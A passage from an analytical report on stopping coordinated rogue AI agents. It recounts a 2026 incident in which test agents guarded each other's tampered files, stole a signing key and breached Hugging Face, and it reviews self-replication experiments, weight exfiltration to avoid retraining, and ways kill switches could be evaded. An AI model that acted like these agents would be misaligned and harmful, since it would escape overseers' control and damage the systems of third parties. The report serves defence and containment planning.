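| 5 | None after about 16 hours and 80 removals |
| 8 | None after about 7 hours and 55 removals |
| 40 | None after about 63 minutes and 42 removals |

A late start can be as bad as slow work. If the team that removes five footholds an hour starts two and a quarter hours late, it will face 50 footholds that together produce five new ones an hour, so it will never catch up.

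The responders can also reduce *b*. If they stop new footholds from appearing, perhaps by replacing a stolen signing key, even the team that removes three an hour will clear all 40 in 13 hours and 20 minutes.

The model assumes that footholds are independent, but agents can make them protect one another. METR found that in July 2026, two agents agreed to guard each other's modified files in OpenAI's package store. They set up programs that checked the files every few seconds and restored any that were missing or changed, so that the protection would continue even if one agent crashed. Deleting such files one at a time would have achieved nothing until responders stopped the programs.

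### The cost of missing one

Now suppose that responders try to remove 22 footholds at once, and each removal independently has a 95% chance of working. The chance that all 22 are gone is

0.95²² ≈ 0.32.

At least one foothold survives about two times in three. If b = 0.1, a single survivor grows back to 40 footholds in about 37 hours on average.

For a 95% chance of removing everything, each removal would have to work about 99.8% of the time. A second pass over all 22 would nearly achieve that if its mistakes were independent of the first pass's, but they often aren't. Trying again may fix a command that failed, but an account nobody knows about will be missing from both lists.

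Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy removes even the footholds that nobody has found. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines in July, and OpenAI later started to rebuild an entire cluster along with its database and storage. But a rebuild can't remove a stolen key from an outside account, or a foothold on a machine that responders wrongly think is clean.

### From June 27 to July 29

OpenAI's response in the July case shows how much a group can keep after each measure.

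| Date in 2026 | What responders did | What the agents could still use |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI investigated an alert but let the run continue | Everything they had |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI took the package store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt the store | The rebuilt store, once tests resumed |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shut the agents out | OpenAI's package store |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI stopped the runs, removed footholds and cut network access | Other running copies of the model |
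| July 23–29 | OpenAI shut down the remaining copies it found | Nothing known |

The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and agents wrote the first message on a new board about 63 hours later, at 16:01 on July 8. That gap makes the rebuild look more effective than it was, because cyber tests didn't resume until July 7. The earliest agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 that day. Within three hours of that start, agents had reached the internet, and within about 19 hours they had a message board.

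The rebuild had erased every old message, and the agents were new instances. But the internal research model behind most of them had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the habit of improvising channels, which probably made a new board a more obvious idea. If so, the group could start again without any old message, credential or machine. Wiping the store couldn't remove what the model had learned, so OpenAI would have had to retrain the model or stop using it.

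On July 13, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out and, according to METR, contacted Modal to have them removed from the customer's container. One agent found that its credential no longer worked and told the others that this line of attack was over. Another got an error message, assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The agents had lost Hugging Face as a target, but they still had access to the package store at OpenAI, where they stole the signing key that same morning.

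The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read hundreds of secrets, took control of one of the machines running the store and created an administrator account.

Early on July 20, responders shut down six *pods* (groups of programs that a cluster runs together) that the agents had created. They also removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. That day OpenAI blocked the test from restarting and initially denied all outgoing network access to programs in the research environment. It later removed the package store from that environment.

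By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models and locked away the models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model and its derivatives. It then found another saved version from the same family, which was handling little traffic, and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI owned the machines and models and needed nobody's permission, yet it took nine days from the first shutdowns to find this last known copy.

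### When the activity drops by itself

A sudden drop in activity may not mean that containment has worked. The mass stoppage early on July 12 came before Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and METR could not establish its cause. The agents that stopped came from at least two batches with different start times.

Some of the most serious actions came after the drop. At 22:59 that night, agents connected their outside base to Hugging Face's private network, and within two hours they had downloaded its source code. They stole the package store's signing key at 08:46 the next morning.

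The message board also outlasted the agents that had built it. METR reports that after July 13, a later set of agents rediscovered it and adopted the earlier agents' method of signing messages. Judging the group by its activity on the afternoon of July 12 would have missed both the agents still at work and the notes that new agents could find.

A better test is whether the group could start again. An operator can run a fresh instance in a sealed copy of the environment and see whether it finds an old channel, a working credential or a way out. A victim that doesn't know which model was used can't run this test, but it can search for any access the group still has and watch for attempts to use old credentials.

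### Botnets that came back

Police and technology companies have had the same problem with botnets, whose operators also replace servers and domain names. Four well-known takedowns had quite different results. (The fourth target, Lumma, was a password-stealing program that its makers rented to other criminals, so it was not a botnet in the strict sense.)

| Target | Takedown | Did responders clean infected computers? | What followed |
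|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | October 2020 | No | Over 140,000 computers infected between November 2020 and early 2022 |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Yes | Return after 291 days, with about 130,000 infected computers by March 2022 |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Yes | A small new campaign after about 100 days |
| Lumma | May 2025 | No | Targeting back to usual levels between June and July |

Microsoft and its partners disabled 120 of the 128 TrickBot servers they had identified. These included 58 of the 59 servers that the operators tried to add during the operation, so the responders were removing servers about as fast as new ones appeared. But they had not cleaned the infected computers, and the operators were free to rebuild.

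The Emotet takedown was more thorough. Police from eight countries took over its servers and used them to send infected computers a replacement program, which removed the malware on April 25, 2021. Emotet returned that November when TrickBot began installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. In the model's terms, the new footholds came from another group, so removing all of Emotet's own footholds would not have prevented its return. The revived Emotet was still much smaller than the original, which had infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021 according to US prosecutors, although the two were counted using different methods.

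The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and used them to make infected computers download an uninstaller. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers. Microsoft reported a new, low-volume Qakbot campaign that December. In 2025 American prosecutors accused the alleged leader of carrying on with other methods after the takedown, which may therefore not have stopped everyone behind Qakbot.

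Lumma recovered fastest. Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 domains. When US prosecutors seized two sites that customers used to log in, the operators announced three new ones the next day, and prosecutors seized those a day later. But the developers were still free and had paying customers. By July the security company Trend Micro found that the number of accounts Lumma targeted had returned to its usual level.

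The two takedowns that cleaned infected computers had more lasting effects than the two that didn't, though four cases are too few to show which method is best. Responders could clean so many computers because they had taken over the channel used to control them.

Taking over a channel may work less well against AI agents than against bots, because a bot runs whatever its controller sends, while an agent may question an instruction. The July agents often obeyed one another's HOLD messages but sometimes ignored them. Before July 13, a responder could have posted a fake HOLD under any agent's name. Once some agents began signing their messages, those that checked signatures might have rejected a fake, though METR found one agent that apparently trusted a signature without checking it. Nobody tried this in July, so it is hard to say whether the agents would have stopped.

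### Removing the coordinator

Whether a group survives losing its coordinator depends partly on how its members communicate. If 40 agents exchange messages only through one of them, removing that agent leaves the other 39 unable to reach one another. If all 40 use a shared spreadsheet, the remaining 39 can still communicate whichever agent is removed. The July group was much closer to the shared-spreadsheet arrangement.

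In *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (2000), Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási studied networks in which a few members have most of the connections. They found that such networks withstand losing random members well but break into disconnected groups if they lose the best-connected ones. This is a good argument for targeting coordinators, but the analysis doesn't account for members forming new connections afterwards.

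People in criminal networks form new connections. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot used Dutch police data to simulate attacks on a network of cannabis growers. They found that the network could become more efficient as it recovered, although its members also became more exposed to the police. They recommend intervening early, before a network has had time to organise itself to withstand disruption.

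AI agents can probably replace a coordinator more easily than a criminal gang can, because another copy of the same model has the same skills. The copy lacks only the coordinator's knowledge and access, and a shared board may supply those. Once the founder of the July board had handed over its notes, losing the founder would have made much less difference.

Removing a coordinator is most likely to break the group if only the coordinator has a credential, a plan or the address of a channel. It may also help if the other agents are waiting for the coordinator's decision. By 03:06 UTC on July 13, agents had prepared an attack on the package store but were waiting for a signal to launch it. They carried it out at 08:46. If responders had removed the agent whose signal they were waiting for before then, the attack might have stalled, or another agent might have given the signal.

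Responders should therefore cut the channel before they remove the coordinator, or at the same time. Otherwise the remaining agents can use the channel to find a successor.

### Acting at once or watching longer

Acting immediately limits the damage, but it may warn the group before responders have found all of its footholds. Watching longer could reveal the rest, but it gives the group time to do more damage and spread.

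A rough calculation can show which consideration matters more. Suppose responders know of 22 footholds and have a 95% chance of removing each one. If they first watch the group for six hours, they can raise that chance to 99%. The group does $2,000 of damage an hour, so watching costs $12,000. If any foothold survives the clean-up, the group returns and does another $50,000 of damage.

| New footholds per existing one, per hour | Footholds after six hours | Chance of removing all of them then | Value of the improvement over acting now |
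|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 80% | About $24,000 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 67% | About $17,000 |
| 0.2 | 73 | 48% | About $8,000 |

In the first two cases, watching is worth the $12,000. In the third, the group spreads so quickly that responders should act at once, even though they know less. Agents can share a new way into a system within minutes, so the case for acting at once is often stronger than it would be against a human team.

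Watching also helps only if someone uses the time to map the group. German investigators worked on Emotet from August 2018 and used what they learned in the takedown of January 2021. Meanwhile, Emotet kept spreading, and German police put the damage in Germany alone at no less than 14.5 million euros. OpenAI got no comparable map from the run that staff allowed to continue after June 27. According to OpenAI, when the store was rebuilt in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't recognise the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

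An operator can often avoid the choice by pausing its agents. A paused agent does no further harm, and investigators can still study its transcript and the files in its sandbox. The main drawback is lost work, which is usually minor for a test run.

A victim can't pause somebody else's agents, but it can limit what they can do while it watches them. It could block large downloads and remove permission to change anything, but leave a few harmless files readable. The agents may notice the limits, as some did when their Hugging Face credentials stopped working.

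### OpenAI's rules for stopping its own agents

In its August report, OpenAI promised faster ways to stop tests. It said it was building a tool that would let responders find and halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or task, without having to track down each run.

OpenAI also described a 30-minute rule for alerts from software that monitors its models' reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software flags something concerning, and the most serious alerts page people at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

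Under the new rule, staff would pause a run when unsure and let it continue only if they had good evidence that the alert was false. On June 27, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. On July 19, the rule would have led to a pause by 13:03 UTC even if notification and review had taken a full hour, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

Half an hour can still be too long, since the July agents needed only 26 minutes to get Hugging Face's production credentials onto their board. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own claim, and METR's investigation did not cover the planned fixes.

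### The September pause and what followed

On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in DNS filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). (DNS turns web names into network addresses.) TechSpot also reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. If so, OpenAI still lacked a reliable way to stop its models two months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

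*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. The company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. Condon notes that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months.

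The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, so the pause must have begun around September 20, several days before the public announcement. That timing supports TechSpot's account, which links the pause to the September escape rather than to the government websites. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23.

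During the pause, OpenAI restricted internet access and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new approach as an "offline world" with several layers of isolation. The Tribune reports that the attacking agents still escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across isolated tasks. They used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which OpenAI says it has since addressed.

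It is encouraging that OpenAI looked for these weaknesses before resuming, but the company said only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A harder route might still exist, and the July agents worked on hard routes for days.

Outside evidence gives more reason for caution. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The reviewers found these weaknesses in a pilot earlier in 2026, so the findings don't show that the October fixes failed. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

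In November, OpenAI introduced a central shutdown system, which appears to fulfil part of the August plan. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that it covers every research workload that gets output from a model, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job requests a unique ID from Control Room. If the job uses agents, it must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.
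2. The job sends its ID with every request for model output.
3. The *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If someone ends the job, Control Room marks the ID as terminated, and the engine refuses further requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier authorisations, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse every request, so an agent that crashed it would also cut itself off.

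This design addresses a weakness of the July response, in which OpenAI kept finding more copies of the model to shut down. An agent that has been cut off can't regain access to the model by changing its message board, password or rented machine. But the July agents belonged to several test runs, so responders would still have to identify every job in a group. Agents must also be unable to use another job's ID. Otherwise, an agent could switch IDs after its job is cut off, just as it could switch to another stolen credential after one is revoked.

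CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that other programs in a stopped job may keep running without the model. It adds that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results, how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have led to a shutdown. The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop the job. If staff take the full 30 minutes to assess an alert, the switch accounts for about 2% of the total delay.

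## Agents that depend on no cooperating provider

OpenAI's shutdown system works because OpenAI runs the model. If the owner of the bicycle shop downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her own computer, no model provider can search for a canary or refuse her price checkers' calls. That leaves the rival's technician with only the forty addresses in her own log.

### What self-hosting changes

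The publisher of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. If somebody steals a model by copying its weights, the developer may recognise the model from the agents' behaviour, but it can't tell from this where the copy is running, and it can't switch the copy off.

An agent that runs on an open-weight model can still depend on a provider. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI sell access to open models, and every call is tied to an account. Chocron and colleagues argue that malicious operators, like other users, often choose hosted models because the best models are hosted and running one yourself takes money and skill. They mention a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

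That advantage may not last long for any given level of ability. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. It also warned that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply.

A self-hosted group may still depend on a single computer. One server can run a model for many instances at once, so the shop's forty instances could share the computer in the back room. A network operator might notice forty machines contacting the same address all night, and unplugging the shared computer would stop all forty instances.

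The group avoids this weakness if every machine runs its own copy of the model, but that takes much more hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that renting a graphics processor (GPU) big enough for Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, costs $1 to $2 an hour. At that rate, forty copies would cost roughly $350,000 to $700,000 a year. A bicycle shop wouldn't pay that, but an intruder could run the copies on other people's machines for free.

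### Does someone always control the machines?

There is a simple argument that somebody can stop even these agents:

1. Agents need computation.
2. Computation needs machines and power, and agents need a network to reach anyone else's systems.
3. Someone controls every machine, power supply and network.
4. So someone can stop the agents.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, since agents can switch machines but can't run without one. But power is a less useful control point than it sounds. Two Nvidia H100 GPUs are enough to run a much larger Qwen model. Together they draw up to 1.4 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater, so an electricity company would have no reason to notice them.

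The third premise is only loosely true, because several people can control different aspects of the same machine. For example, the owner of a hijacked server can cut its power while an intruder holds the administrator's password. In July, the Modal customer whose application the agents used as their base could have shut it down at any time, but would first have had to know that something was wrong.

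Large companies can be in the same position. METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Those agents would be running on the company's own machines, and the company would have full legal and technical power to stop them.

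The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Even if every machine has someone who can switch it off, there may be no one who can switch them all off, and a machine will keep running if the people who can switch it off don't do so.

Suppose agents run on 1,000 hijacked machines with 1,000 different owners. If 60% of the remaining owners act on a warning each day, 64 machines are still running agents after three days and about two after a week. But if 5% of owners never read the warnings, 50 machines will keep running agents indefinitely, and by the replacement calculation described earlier, those may be enough to rebuild the group.

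A host may also refuse to help, or operate in a country whose authorities ignore foreign requests. Other networks can then stop carrying its traffic. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers controlled several large spam botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately, but recovered within months as the spammers moved to other hosts. Disconnecting a host also leaves its machines running, and few governments would cut off a whole country to isolate a small number of servers.

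A more defensible conclusion is that each machine has someone who could stop or isolate it if they knew about it, were willing to act, and did so before the agents moved on.

### Could agents keep themselves running?

So far a human operator has supplied the machines or planned the hijacking. Agents would be harder to stop if they could find their own machines, copy themselves and earn enough to cover their costs. METR analysed this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) and found no decisive barrier to large numbers of such agents. But its analysis was about future models, and researchers have since tested many of the skills involved.

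AISI tests whether models can obtain model weights and computing power, install a copy and keep it running. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

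AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. An agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing, whereas the tests score simplified versions of each step separately. AISI treats failure as good evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success on every task as proof that it can.

Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety group Palisade Research, combined the steps in May 2026. They told each agent to break into a server, find login details there, copy a model and its supporting software onto the server, and run the copy. The Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights.

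| Agent's model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, and counting those runs as failures would lower its rate to 15%. Excluding refusals makes more sense for the Qwen models, since a hostile operator could remove their safeguards first.

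Breaking into a machine was often easier than copying the model onto it. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs but left a working copy in only nine. The copies could continue the attack. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention after the initial prompt.

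The researchers made the task much easier than a real attack. Each target had one simple flaw, no defences, accessible login details and a suitable GPU. The agent also knew which target to attack. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would attract attention.

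His first objection is somewhat weaker since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of a real company. But those agents didn't have to move their model, so the July case isn't evidence against his point about size. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes and would take about 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. A dentist's office would have good reason to investigate such a transfer, but Air and colleagues point out that companies working with AI routinely move files of that size.

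The researchers also cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for an agent to make a copy. Even if each copy made only one more a day, a single copy would become 1,024 in ten days. But the agents would probably run out of suitable machines first. Few servers reachable from the internet have the right GPUs, and the researchers think finding vulnerable ones is likely to be the main obstacle.

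An agent might try to avoid this problem by training a smaller successor. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had one of the smallest existing language models teach a new model from its own output. This took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and passed on only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that reproducing this way still takes too much compute for large models. Copying the weights takes much less, but he expects that, for now, the size of the weights will make it easy to detect a model spreading in secret.

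Better small models would weaken that protection. Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026*, reports that Anthropic thinks models are getting close to copying themselves onto new hardware and keeping themselves running. This is a second-hand account of a forecast, not a test result.

By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no agents try to spread spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Deliberate release by a person seems the more immediate danger, because it doesn't depend on whether an agent would try to spread on its own.

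### Malware that calls a language model

Criminals and spies already use malware that gets instructions from a language model while it runs. In the best-known cases, a company hosted the model and could have cut off the malware's access to it.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian military hackers known as APT28. The malware sent requests to a Qwen model and ran the commands it returned. Although Qwen is open-weight, LameHug reached it through Hugging Face's hosted service, using revocable access keys. The security company SentinelOne found hundreds of different keys in the samples, presumably included so that the malware would keep working if it lost some of them.

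Other malware uses the victim's own access to AI models. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular programming tool, prompted AI assistants already installed on developers' computers to search for secrets, and the calls went through the victims' accounts.

Some reports of new AI malware describe prototypes. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it came from a research project at New York University. It ran an open-weight OpenAI model on whatever server the operator chose. In November 2025, Google described PromptFlux, which uses Gemini to rewrite its own code, but found no sign that it could yet break into a victim's system.

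| Program | Where the model runs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Hosted service | Real attacks |
| Malicious Nx versions | Hosted services, through victims' accounts | Real attacks |
| PromptFlux | Hosted service | In development when reported |
| PromptLock | Operator's own server | University prototype |
| Air and colleagues' agents | Attacked machines, for the Qwen agents | Laboratory test |
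| Toronto worm | Hijacked GPU machines | Laboratory test |

The last of these comes closest to a self-sufficient attack. Rogue AI Agent Tracker, an anonymous website, reports that a team led from the University of Toronto built a worm that spread through a test network of 33 machines and ran its reasoning on the GPUs it captured. The site adds that this was not a public outbreak and that the worm did not pay for itself. As of June 2026, the site had not yet documented an agent surviving for long in the wild or acquiring new infrastructure independently.

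O'Reilly likewise said in May that he knew of no real attack that had spread by copying a local language model. But he is only one expert, and malware with its own model would be harder to discover because no model provider could report it.

### RAND's last resorts

If agents did spread worldwide, contacting owners one by one could be far too slow. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three drastic alternatives. He chose measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. They are meant for an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, so they would not be appropriate for a group like the one in July.

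| Option | How it would work | Main obstacle | Who else would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions high above the Earth damage electronics | Buildings shield equipment, and each explosion covers a limited area | Anyone who needs electricity or communications, and everyone if it starts a nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | Operators withdraw routes, disable the name system or disconnect cables and exchanges | Too many alternative routes and too many operators | Banks, emergency services, industry |
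| Opposing AI | Software spreads to the same machines and deletes the rogue AI or uses up its computing power | Nobody knows whether it would win | Owners of those machines, and others if it escapes control |

Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack.

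The domain name system looks like the easiest target for an internet shutdown. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep local copies of the records, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead of names. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned submarine cables. Even a complete shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

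Vermeer thinks using another AI to fight a rogue AI is more likely to work than the alternatives, partly because the opposing AI could legally use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. But he calls the idea highly speculative. An AI with enough freedom to beat the rogue one might be just as hard to control.

None of the three looks reliable, and Vermeer concludes that governments should plan with partners in advance and concentrate on preventing such a crisis. Two AI companies, however, have relaxed their own rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped it from the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI's framework no longer makes releases depend on it.

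### Narrower measures

Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better when responders can identify specific targets. Attribution therefore matters even in an extreme case. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents, participants playing senior US officials found that they had to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

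Suppose a group runs 200 copies of a small model: 60 on machines rented under false names, 120 on hijacked machines and 20 on its own. No single measure would reach all the copies, but several together might.

**Hosts** can shut down the 60 rented machines. Even if the machines were rented under false names, hosts can still look for a shared start-up script or regular traffic between them. Wrongly closing an account cuts off one customer's service, which is a much smaller mistake than shutting down the internet.

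**Payment firms** can make the machines hard to replace. The group needs a way to pay the $2,880 a day that 60 machines cost at $2 an hour each. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods they studied. An operator who renews a dozen rentals with stolen cards might also depend on a few payment firms, though cryptocurrency makes that easier to avoid. Freezing accounts doesn't affect the 120 hijacked machines, because the group pays no rent for them.

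**Network operators** can warn the owners of those machines and disconnect any who don't respond until their machines are clean. This also helps with the inattentive 5%, who will probably notice losing their internet connection even if they ignore emails. But some customers, such as hospitals, may need to stay connected while they remove the intruder, so the operator should block only their traffic to the group's other machines.

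The 20 machines the operator owns are the hardest to reach. Police can seize them if they know where they are and the local authorities agree. Otherwise, outside networks can block the machines' addresses until the operator finds new ones. Meanwhile, potential victims can fix the flaws and replace the credentials that the agents rely on, as Hugging Face did in July. Those steps would have worked just as well if the model had been running on privately owned hardware.
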